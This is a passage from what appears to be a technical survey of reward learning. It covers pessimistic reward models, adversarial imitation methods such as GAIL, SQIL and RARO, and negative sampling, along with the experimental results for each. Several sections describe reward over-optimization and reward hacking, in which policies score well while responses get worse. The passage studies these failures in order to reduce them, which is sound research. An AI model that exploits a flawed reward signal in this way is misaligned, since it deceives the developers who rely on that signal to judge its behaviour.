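Hu and colleagues tested PDS on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d. The results below are for 50,000 labeled and 100,000 unlabeled transitions, averaged over five runs. A score of about 0 means random behavior and 100 means expert behavior. "Medium" data come from a moderately good policy. Every method used the same offline learning algorithm, and the last column gives that algorithm's score with the true rewards for all the data.

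| Robot | Labeled data | Unlabeled data | UDS | Prediction alone | PDS | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | medium | medium | 58.7 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 66.3 |
| Hopper | expert | random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper | random | expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker2d | medium | medium | 70.8 | 71.4 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| Walker2d | expert | random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
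| Walker2d | random | expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

UDS failed almost completely when the unlabeled data came from an expert, because it labeled the best behavior available as worthless. Prediction alone did badly when the labels covered only expert behavior and the unlabeled data were random. PDS beat prediction alone in all six cases and lost to UDS only on Hopper with random unlabeled data. That loss is uncertain because an appendix to the paper lists PDS's score on the same task as 61.5 instead of 42.7. The appendix also lists 77.6 instead of 39.5 on the corresponding Walker2d task, with no explanation for either difference.

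The last column casts doubt on the idea that PDS does better by estimating rewards more accurately. On Walker2d with expert unlabeled data, the learner scored 15.8 with the true rewards and 95.3 with ordinary predictions, so more accurate rewards can't explain the difference. The altered rewards may have changed which parts of the data the offline algorithm imitated.

The appendix has better evidence for the penalty itself. Hu and colleagues compared PDS with using ten reward networks without a penalty. On Walker2d with expert labels and random unlabeled data, PDS scored 77.6 and the networks without the penalty scored 18.9.

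They also tested four door and drawer tasks from Meta-World, each borrowing unlabeled data from the others. Average scores were 52.4 without the borrowed data, 57.2 with UDS, 105.5 with reward prediction alone and 119.1 with PDS. Most of the improvement over UDS therefore came from predicting rewards, and a smaller part came from lowering the uncertain ones.

### Choosing which transitions to label

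A designer who can collect a few more labels can use the same uncertainty to choose which states to label. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, start from a bound much like the one for PDS. In their bound, the part that labels can reduce depends on reward uncertainty in the states that an optimal policy visits, so labels elsewhere may make the reward model more accurate without improving the policy.

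Nobody knows in advance which states an optimal policy visits, so their method, SURE, estimates this as it goes. It fits a PDS reward model to the current labels, learns a policy, and picks out the transitions to which that policy assigns the highest value. It then estimates how likely each unlabeled transition is to lead toward them. This gives a weight $\rho$, which SURE mixes with the frequency of transitions in the data in case the current value estimates are wrong. SURE asks for the reward of the transition with the highest

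$$\rho(s,a)\,\frac{\sigma(s,a)^2}{1+\sigma(s,a)^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the square root from the PDS formula. In the example with one feature per action, the fraction is $1/(n+2)$. An action without labels therefore gets 0.5 and one with 99 labels about 0.01, so SURE would ask about the well-labeled action first only if its weight were more than 50 times as large.

Zhang and colleagues measured what percentage of states needed labels for the policy to reach 95% of the return it achieved with every reward labeled. They averaged the results over 50 trials.

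| Task | SURE | Uncertainty only | Reachability only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 1.46% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.51% | 2.88% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.71% | 2.49% | 4.10% | 7.06% |

On HalfCheetah, with 200,000 transitions, this is the difference between roughly 1,400 labels and 14,000. In the mazes, choosing labels by uncertainty alone was barely better than choosing at random, because a maze has many unfamiliar corners that no good route passes through. The closest competitor there, which chooses the labels most likely to show which candidate policy is best, needed 0.32% in the medium maze and 0.64% in the large one.

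All the labels came from the tasks' known reward functions, so the experiments don't test SURE with inconsistent human raters. Every selection method used PDS to score the remaining data. The comparison is therefore good evidence for choosing labels carefully, but it doesn't test whether pessimistic scores are better than ordinary predictions.

### Low estimates from several reward models

For language models, the main purpose of pessimism is to prevent reward over-optimization, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the responses get worse. A common approach is to train several reward models on the same human comparisons and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. In 2023 Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the minimum, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026),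 in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, report that the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization in those experiments, and show that all three are related to a single formula:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

Here $r_1,\dots,r_K$ are the scores of the $K$ reward models. The formula gives the expected reward if an adversary can shift probability toward the lower scores but is penalized for doing so. The result approaches the average score as $\beta$ grows, because the penalty grows with it, and approaches the minimum as $\beta$ approaches 0. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the adjusted reward is exactly $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

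The approximation can be very inaccurate when scores aren't normally distributed. For example, if eight of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −2, the average is 1.2.

| $\beta$ | Full formula | Average minus variance term |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 |

In the last row, the variance rule gives the response a much lower score than any of the ten models did. The variance estimate is also noisy in small ensembles. Hahami and colleagues calculate a relative error of about 71% with five models. By the same calculation, it would take about 200 models to reduce this to 10%. They still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the full formula is sensitive to a single low score. Their argument is mathematical, and they don't test how the choice affects response quality.

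### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Prediction error, like disagreement, can measure uncertainty. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network on typical responses from the language model to predict the reward model's internal features. The network should predict well on responses like those it was trained on and badly on unusual ones, so they subtract its prediction error from the reward. Some optimistic exploration methods add the same kind of error to the reward as a bonus.

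Yu and colleagues tested this on best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes $N$ responses and the program returns the one with the highest score. A larger $N$ gives the program more good responses to choose from, but also more overrated ones. The test used a language model with 3 billion parameters and three sets of reasoning problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best value of $N$ and at $N=512$.

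| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and also raised peak accuracy. On the other two sets, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model worked best. The reward model was evidently misleading on BIG-Bench Hard, where the response it scored highest out of 512 was correct only 1.7% of the time.

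Part of the improvement may come from getting the model to follow format instructions. Yu and colleagues describe a long, wrong solution that didn't give its answer in the required form. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. This solution deserved the lower rank, but a penalty for unfamiliarity could just as easily demote a correct solution written in an unusual way.

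Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in the responses from the reward model's training data. If this model gives a token zero probability, their method assigns that token the lowest possible value during reinforcement learning. Other tokens keep their ordinary values, so the policy can still combine familiar tokens into responses that nobody has rated. Neural networks of this kind never output a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the method needs a cutoff, and the choice of cutoff determines how much new behavior the policy can try.

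To check whether the line between supported and unsupported tokens is useful, Dai and colleagues took responses that a policy produced during training and compared the reward model's preferences with those of a stronger reward model that stood in for human judgment. The two agreed on 75.91% of comparisons when the responses contained only supported tokens and on 58.10% when they didn't, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on. Dai and colleagues report that their method prevented over-optimization better than the alternatives they tested. The agreement rates are a good reason to distrust the reward model's scores for unsupported responses, but they don't show that those responses are bad, as giving them the minimum value assumes.

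A designer can also scale the reward down instead of subtracting from it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) scales rewards according to uncertainty about both the reward model and human preferences. It reports 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in simple grid worlds, where reward hacking means that an agent scores well without doing what people want. The designer has to watch the sign of the reward, because shrinking a negative reward toward zero raises it.

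### Training a reward model against its own favorites

Another approach does without an explicit measure of uncertainty. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, look for responses that the reward model may be overrating and lower their scores. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model. For each prompt, a language model writes 64 responses and PET selects the one with the highest score. Training then adjusts the reward model $r$ to minimize

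$$\big(\text{average score of selected responses}-\text{average score of reference responses}\big)+\beta L(r),$$

where the reference responses come from a model trained to imitate the dataset and $L(r)$ is the usual loss on human comparisons. Lowering a score is cheap if no comparison supports it. If people have consistently preferred similar responses, lowering the score increases $L(r)$, and a large enough $\beta$ prevents it. PET therefore applies a low default only to the unrated responses that optimization would favor, and only as far as the human data allow.

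Xu and colleagues used PET to train a 1-billion-parameter language model to summarize online posts. A larger language model compared its summaries with ones written by people. The table shows how often the larger model chose the smaller model's summary, for training with and without the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

| Reward model | With the usual penalty | Without it |
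|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, but the one trained with PET did not. This is strong evidence that PET reduced over-optimization but much weaker evidence that it improved the summaries, because PET's 40.8% is barely above the 40.2% that the ordinary reward model achieved with the penalty. In direct comparisons with six alternatives, the PET policy won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time.

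Combining the two forms of caution lowered the result to 36.0%. The best PET policy had moved much further from the reference policy than the usual penalty would allow, so the penalty rules out at least some good behavior.

PET also helped with best-of-N sampling. With 64 responses, the judge preferred the selected summary 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the ordinary reward model. The gain ranged from 2.6 to 9.8 percentage points for other numbers of responses between 16 and 128. On a second task, writing positive endings for film reviews, PET with reinforcement learning scored 98.3, while the ordinary reward model with the usual penalty scored 91.8. The program that scored the endings had also supplied the training preferences, so the score directly measures the true objective.

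### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

A penalty for uncertainty only helps if the estimated uncertainty is high where the scores are wrong. Reward models in an ensemble usually learn from the same comparisons, so they can learn the same mistake. If all five members of an ensemble have learned to score apologies highly, they will all give a high score to a response full of them. The variance will be close to zero, and even the minimum will be high. Dai and colleagues make this objection to ensembles, and it is consistent with an earlier paper by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), which concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

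The linear formula in PDS has a similar weakness if the features leave something out. Suppose a robot's features record whether it reached the door but not whether it knocked over a vase on the way. After 99 labels for careful trips with an average reward of 0.8, PDS would give another careful trip a pessimistic reward of 0.69. It would give the same reward to a trip that knocks over the vase, because the two trips have identical features and so get the same penalty for uncertainty.

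Yu and colleagues found direct evidence of the problem when they varied the network that detects unfamiliar responses. Larger networks predicted the reward model's features more accurately, with an error of about 0.13 instead of 0.24 to 0.28, but accuracy on GSM8K at $N=512$ was lower, at 78.4% to 80.2% instead of 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks also predicting well on unusual responses, and so no longer detecting them. The choice of features mattered even more. When the network predicted the output of a random network, accuracy reached at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% in the same test when it predicted the reward model's features, as in their method.

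One reply is to calibrate the uncertainty estimates against real judgments. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* trains a reward model to output a range of plausible rewards instead of a single score, then uses held-out data to adjust the range until it contains the true reward as often as it should. Hahami and colleagues recommend recording how strongly raters prefer a response, since ordinary training treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same. Both measures should make the uncertainty estimates more accurate for responses like those in the dataset. But Liu and colleagues' warning about reward scores also applies to these estimates, which can still be wrong for the unfamiliar responses that training favors.

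PET doesn't need calibration because it tests the reward model on the responses that model scores highest. It searches only 64 samples, so it can miss an overrated response that the starting model almost never writes. The final policy moved far from the starting model and still produced good summaries, which is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a small model and two tasks.

Collecting more human judgments is the most direct remedy, but using uncertainty to choose what to label works poorly when the reward model is confidently wrong. SURE would rarely select such a case for labeling, because low uncertainty gives it a low selection score. A designer can guard against this by reserving part of the labeling budget for the policy's highest-reward behavior, however certain the reward model appears.

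## Using the learner's own behavior as negative examples

Before reinforcement learning begins, PET lowers the scores of responses that a language model favors. Adversarial imitation methods such as GAIL lower scores throughout training, and they do so for everything the learner does. They need demonstrations of the task but no ratings.

### How GAIL works

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, designed GAIL for a learner that has a fixed set of demonstrations and can't ask the expert for more. GAIL starts with a policy and a classifier, both with random weights, and repeats three steps:

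1. The policy acts in the environment. The resulting trajectories are its rollouts.
2. The classifier trains on steps from the demonstrations, labeled 1, and steps from the rollouts, labeled 0.
3. The policy trains to get more reward from the updated classifier.

If $D(s,a)$ is the classifier's probability that a step came from the expert, the classifier's training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[\log(1-D(s,a))],$$

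and the policy's reward is $-\log(1-D(s,a))$. A step with $D=0.1$ earns 0.11, and one with $D=0.9$ earns 2.30. The original paper had the labels the other way round, but most current code uses the ones given here, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025).

Ho and Ermon prove that, with an ideal classifier, training the policy minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the expert's behavior and the learner's. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and it is zero only if they are identical. Here it covers both the states the learner reaches and its actions in them. Behavioral cloning only trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, so a small mistake can take the policy into states the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow.

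Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while behavioral cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with a simple arm. Ho and Ermon also report that GAIL needed a lot of interaction with the environment, about as much as training the expert from the true reward had taken.

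### Replacing the classifier with ones and zeros

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) showed that an agent can learn in much the same way without a classifier. The method, soft Q imitation learning, puts the demonstrations into the agent's replay buffer with a reward of 1 and adds everything the agent does with a reward of 0. Each training batch is half demonstrations and half the agent's own experience.

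With these rewards, the agent learns the long-run value of each action rather than simply learning to avoid whatever it has just done. An action in an unfamiliar state can therefore have a high value if it leads back to a state in the demonstrations. Reddy and colleagues tested this in a car racing game by turning the car 90 degrees at the start so that it faced off the track, a situation that never appeared in the demonstrations. The table gives average scores over three training runs.

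| Starting position | Behavioral cloning | GAIL | SQIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the demonstrations | 698 | −66 | 704 | 704 |
| Turned 90 degrees | −45 | −97 | 375 | 480 |

The cloned policy tended to drive straight onto the grass, while SQIL turned back to the road. GAIL failed from both starting positions, probably because its classifier had to learn from images, which Reddy and colleagues also found difficult in Atari games. On two simulated robot tasks that didn't use images, SQIL and GAIL performed about equally well.

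A test on a lunar landing game shows why the agent's own behavior should get a reward of zero. From an unfamiliar starting position, SQIL landed successfully 89% of the time. When rollouts from a random policy got the zeros instead, it succeeded only 47% of the time. Random rollouts cover fewer of the states that a partly trained agent reaches.

### Classifiers for successful outcomes

Demonstrating a task from start to finish can be difficult. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduces VICE, a method that requires only examples of the outcome, such as pictures of an object in the right place. VICE trains a classifier with these examples as positives and the current policy's behavior as negatives.

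*SERL* (2024) explains that if a success classifier is trained only once, reinforcement learning may find states that the classifier wrongly scores as successes. VICE adds such states to the negatives as soon as the policy visits them. Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose negatives came from a random policy, and with a reward of 1 for true success and 0 otherwise. The table gives the final distance from the goal, averaged over five runs.

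| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving through a maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushing an object | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The four-legged robot started 3 meters from its goal, so it made almost no progress with the fixed classifier. On two tasks, VICE even did better than training on the true success signal, because its classifier gives partial credit for getting closer. VICE also uses a different kind of classifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives. Still, the results are consistent with the lunar landing test, where negatives from the current policy were more useful than random ones.

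VICE originally required each success example to include an action as well as a state, and actions are awkward for a person to provide. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) removed this requirement for work on real robots. It also let a person label selected states at the program's request, which can correct some of the automatic negative labels.

### What happens as the policy improves

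GAIL, SQIL and VICE all label the learner's behavior as bad, however good it becomes. A simple calculation shows what this does to the scores. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of demonstrations and rollouts, and a share $\eta$ of the rollouts is indistinguishable from the demonstrations. The other rollouts are recognizably worse. Out of 100 demonstrations and 100 rollouts, $100+100\eta$ examples then look good, and 100 of these have the label 1. An ideal classifier can do no better than to give each of them the probability

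$$D_{\text{good}}=\frac{100}{100+100\eta}=\frac{1}{1+\eta}.$$

Recognizably bad behavior gets a score of 0. The next table shows how the score for good behavior changes, along with the three rewards engineers commonly compute from it.

| Share of good rollouts, $\eta$ | Score $D$ | $\log D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D-\log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | unlimited | unlimited |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | −0.10 | 2.40 | 2.30 |
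| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.41 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The behavior is equally good in every row, and only the number of good examples with the wrong label differs. With $k$ rollouts for every demonstration, the score becomes $1/(1+k\eta)$, so ten rollouts would lower it to 0.17 at $\eta=0.5$. This is a good reason to balance the two classes.

The same thing happens in SQIL without a classifier. Expert-like steps have a reward of 1 in the demonstrations and 0 in the agent's own experience, so their average reward in a balanced batch is also $1/(1+\eta)$. Reddy and colleagues note this decay and that balanced batches keep the average from falling below one half. They found that the decay did no harm if they stopped training once the agent's loss had settled.

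For imitation, the decline is intended. When the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the classifier can't tell them apart and outputs 0.5 everywhere, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes. Every action then earns the same reward, so the reward gives no basis for changing the policy. Ho and Ermon wanted a policy that imitates the expert, and used the classifier only to train it.

A reusable reward model should give a successful attempt the same high score no matter who made it or when it is scored. Suppose a company trains a robot to put cups on a shelf and keeps the classifier to train a second robot. If the first robot now always succeeds, the classifier gives a correctly placed cup a score of 0.5. Its recent negatives are all successes, so nothing in its current training data keeps the score for a dropped cup below 0.5. A copy saved earlier in training might work better, because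 an ideal classifier still ranks successes above failures as long as some rollouts fail, even as the gap between their scores shrinks.

Fu and colleagues' classifier partly avoids this problem. It has the form $D=p/(p+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the policy's probability of taking the action and $p$ is the part the classifier learns. When $D$ reaches 0.5, $p$ equals $\pi$, so $p$ is still higher for the actions the trained policy prefers.

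Real classifiers can do worse than the calculation suggests. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, trained GAIL on 50 demonstrations of a simulated arm lifting an object and held out other expert demonstrations for testing. An ideal classifier would score both sets alike. As training continued, GAIL's classifier still recognized the demonstrations it had trained on but classified fewer and fewer of the held-out ones as successes. It had evidently learned details of the training demonstrations that a new successful attempt wouldn't reproduce.

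This kind of overfitting is one reason Xu and Denil propose treating rollouts as a mixture of successes and failures. SQIL's rewards are the extreme case of this overfitting. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) compares such rewards to a fully overfitted reward model, which gives 1 to every demonstration and 0 to everything else.

### Dropping the highest-scoring negatives

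A designer can also remove the rollouts most likely to have the wrong label. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) does this in AGILE, a method for teaching an agent to follow instructions such as putting a red circle above a blue square. The reward model's positive examples are instructions paired with pictures of the completed task, and its negatives are instructions paired with states the agent reached while trying to follow them. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the reward model scores its current state above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

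Before each update, AGILE ranks a batch of supposed negatives by the reward model's score, discards the highest-scoring ones and keeps a fraction $\rho$. The best setting was $\rho=25\%$. With a perfect ranking, this removes every false negative as long as no more than 75% of the agent's states are successes. At 90%, the filter would keep 25 of every 100 states, and 15 of those would be false negatives. With balanced classes, a success would then score $1/(1+0.6)$, or 0.63, compared with 0.53 without the filter.

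These percentages refer to states, and a successful episode includes many states from before the agent reached the goal. Episodes lasted 30 steps, so an agent that completed an instruction in ten steps and then stayed put would spend about two thirds of its time in successful states. This helps explain how the filter could still work for an agent that almost always succeeded.

With $\rho=25\%$, AGILE followed instructions 99.5% of the time in a small grid world. With the true reward alone, the same learning algorithm learned more slowly than AGILE, but it reached 99.9% when an extra training task was added. When AGILE kept more of the negatives, it learned faster at first, but its success rate began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps, and the reward model's accuracy also fell. This is direct evidence that labeling good behavior as bad can undo earlier progress.

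The reward model denied a deserved reward less than 3% of the time, even though this is the mistake that the wrong labels would most obviously cause. When the filter kept too many negatives, the model increasingly rewarded states that didn't satisfy the instruction. This may be because training on contradictory labels made it worse at distinguishing a completed task from a near miss.

AGILE's filter also tends to throw out states that fool the reward model, because they get high scores too. VICE's negatives are useful largely because they include such states. Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledge that a very small $\rho$ may remove the most informative negatives, and recommend tuning it for each task.

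They also tested whether the reward model was reusable. After training, they made all red squares immovable, and success on instructions involving them fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the reward model and used it to train the policy further, which raised success to 69.3%. The reward model was therefore still useful after the agent had become very good. However, most of the affected instructions were still possible to carry out, and the agent didn't recover its earlier performance.

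### Preferring demonstrations to a language model's own samples

Developers of language models often have many good responses but few ratings. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the responses and is a form of behavioral cloning. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, added a further stage called SPIN. In each round, the current model $p_{\text{old}}$ writes a response $y'$ to a prompt for which the dataset has a response $y$. Training a new model $p_{\text{new}}$ then minimizes $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where

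$$m=\lambda\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}-\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y')}{p_{\text{old}}(y')}\right].$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with a response's reward equal to $\lambda$ times the change in its log probability. It treats the dataset's response as the winner of every comparison, even if the model's own response was better.

Unlike GAIL, SPIN doesn't train a separate classifier. An ideal update multiplies the old probability of each response by $(p_{\text{data}}/p_{\text{old}})^{1/\lambda}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose an answer makes up 4% of the model's responses but 1% of the data. The ideal update lowers its probability to 1% with $\lambda=1$, or to 2% before rescaling with $\lambda=2$. The answer's quality doesn't affect the update. Once the model matches the data, the two sides of the comparison cancel out on average and training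 stops.

Chen and colleagues applied SPIN to a 7-billion-parameter model, using 50,000 prompts from a dataset the model had already been trained on. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32. The gains then shrank toward zero, but Chen and colleagues reported no decline in the score. After one round, the score was comparable to that of a model trained on about 62,000 preference comparisons, and after two rounds it was higher.

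This was a favorable test for the low default. Chen and colleagues describe the dataset's responses as human, but they note that OpenAI's models produced the dialogues. A small model was therefore learning to prefer a stronger model's answers to its own, which were probably worse most of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of target responses limits how good the model can become.

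Later results show that the same assumption can do harm. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) used a similar procedure as one of its baselines. The procedure ran three rounds of direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, always labeling the expert's answer as better than the model's own. The table shows accuracy on a set of mathematics problems for models of three sizes, in billions of parameters, and includes the paper's own method, RARO.

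| Training | 1.5 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 29.6% | 39.4% | 44.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 35.7% | 39.0% | 42.3% |
| Expert answers preferred to own samples | 33.0% | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| RARO | 41.3% | 49.1% | 57.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 50.9% | 55.8% | 66.2% |

At all three sizes, training models to prefer expert answers gave worse results than the supervised fine-tuning it started from. The two larger models also did worse than before any of this training. The table gives only the best of the three rounds, so it doesn't show whether accuracy fell from one round to the next.

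False negatives are a likely cause. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model solved 42.3% of the test problems, so a similar share of the answers it wrote for training may have been correct and still counted as losses. False negatives should be rarer in poetry, since a language model acting as judge preferred the fine-tuned models' poems to the experts' at most 5.9% of the time. The preference method raised poetry scores for the two larger models, from 57.4 to 69.8 and from 65.4 to 66.5. But it lowered the smallest model's score from 53.7 to 48.6, so false negatives can't be the whole explanation.

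### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Other recent work trains an explicit reward model from the same data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this as an alternative for tasks without comparisons or checkable answers. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) train a policy and a reward model together. The reward model learns to separate the demonstrations from the policy's responses, and the policy learns to produce responses with a high reward.

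In theory, the reward doesn't have to flatten out when the policy catches up with the demonstrations. Suppose training penalizes the policy for diverging from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with strength $\beta$. The best policy for a reward $r$ is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. If this policy matches the demonstrations, the reward must be

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

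A response that experts give eight times as often as the reference model does keeps a reward $2.08\beta$ higher than a response that both give equally often. The rewards have to stay unequal because the penalty would otherwise pull the policy back to the reference model. However, such a reward measures how typical a response is of the experts, which isn't always how good it is.

Cai and colleagues started from this theory but used a language model as the reward model, or critic. The critic reasoned about an answer before deciding whether the expert or the policy wrote it. When it judged answers one at a time, it had the same problem as GAIL. As the policy's answers approached the expert's, the critic ended up guessing, and training became unstable.

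RARO therefore gives the critic an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, and lets it answer that they are tied. The critic gets a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer and, in one setting for the mathematics problems, 0.55 for a tie. A tie then gives it a higher expected reward than a guess whenever its chance of being right is below 55%. The policy also gets a fixed partial reward for a tie, instead of the random 0 or 1 it would get if the critic guessed. RARO also mixes the policy's old answers into the critic's training data, so the critic still trains on early failures after the policy has stopped producing them.

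The smallest model's accuracy was 41.3% with all of these features. It fell to 38.6% without ties, 36.9% when the critic judged single answers and 35.4% without the old answers. Each figure had a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so the evidence is weaker for ties than for the old answers. Cai and colleagues report that the reward on validation problems kept rising during training when every feature was in place.

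*Right in the Right Way* (2026) places RARO among several recent methods that replace an automatic answer checker with a classifier. On mathematics, RARO did much better than the other methods without a checker, but training with a checker gave accuracies 6.7 to 9.6 percentage points higher.

A simpler design restricts the classifier's inputs. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) trains a small classifier on a few features that describe a whole response. It reports improvements both from using the classifier's score to choose among responses and from using it as a reward in reinforcement learning. With so few features, the classifier is less able to memorize particular demonstrations, and a person can inspect what it rewards. But two responses with the same features get the same score, even if one is much better.

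RARO's critic also remained useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the policy write 16 answers to each mathematics problem and used the critic to run a knockout tournament among them. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6% for the smallest model and from 49.1% to 57.9% for the middle one. The critic could therefore often pick the better of two answers even when neither came from an expert. However, it had trained on answers from the same policy, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would judge a different model's answers.

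## Constructing negative examples from mismatched or random responses

GAIL and similar methods get their negative examples by running the policy. A designer whose reward model takes an instruction as input can get them more easily, because the same behavior can be good for one instruction and bad for another. A recipe for lentil soup, for example, is a useless answer to a question about tax. The designer can therefore make negative examples from a dataset of good ones by pairing the recorded responses with the wrong instructions. The designer can also damage a good response, such as by changing a number in it or playing a video backwards. In this approach, called negative sampling, the rule that constructs an example also labels it, so nobody reviews the results.

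### Swapping responses between prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses random responses to correct a fault in reward models. People usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so both are on topic, and a reward model can often predict the winner from the responses alone. In the paper's 700,000 training comparisons, the longer response won about 60% of the time. The paper classes length, bold type and stock opening phrases as artifacts, meaning features that help predict the label but don't make an answer better.

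In the original dataset, each prompt has one response that people chose and one that they rejected. The program shuffles the dataset twice, which gives each prompt four more responses from two other prompts. It then labels pairs of responses by rule.

| Pair of responses | Label |
|---|---|
| Both belong to the prompt | The human choice stands |
| One belongs to the prompt, one comes from outside | The prompt's own response wins |
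| Both come from outside | Tie |

Liu and colleagues rank a prompt's own responses, even those that people rejected, above responses taken from other prompts. They assume that a rejected response is still an acceptable answer, since a language model usually wrote it for that prompt.

Six responses make 15 pairs, one of which is the original comparison. Of the 14 new pairs, eight are mixed, pairing one of the prompt's own responses with one from another prompt, and six are ties between two responses from other prompts. Across the whole dataset, every response wins four mixed pairs under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. Its length and formatting are the same each time, so only its fit with the prompt can predict the label in these pairs.

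Many of the new pairs are too easy to be worth training on. Liu and colleagues therefore first trained an ordinary reward model and ran it on a random half of the new pairs. They kept a pair only if the predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the label, with ties labeled 0.5. About a third of the pairs passed. Together with the original comparisons, these pairs made up the 2.4 million training examples for the final model, the robust reward model (RRM).

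### Effects on accuracy and on the policy

RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

| Category | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8 | 96.5 |
| Chat Hard | 51.5 | 65.6 |
| Safety | 78.5 | 83.9 |
| Reasoning | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Average | 80.6 | 84.2 |

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), Srivastava, Singh and colleagues repeated the comparison on another dataset, with three base models and two types of reward model. RRM gained 7 to 13 percentage points on Chat Hard in all six cases. Its effect on the other categories was less consistent, with safety falling in two cases and reasoning in one. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), by a separate group, also reports that adding random responses was effective.

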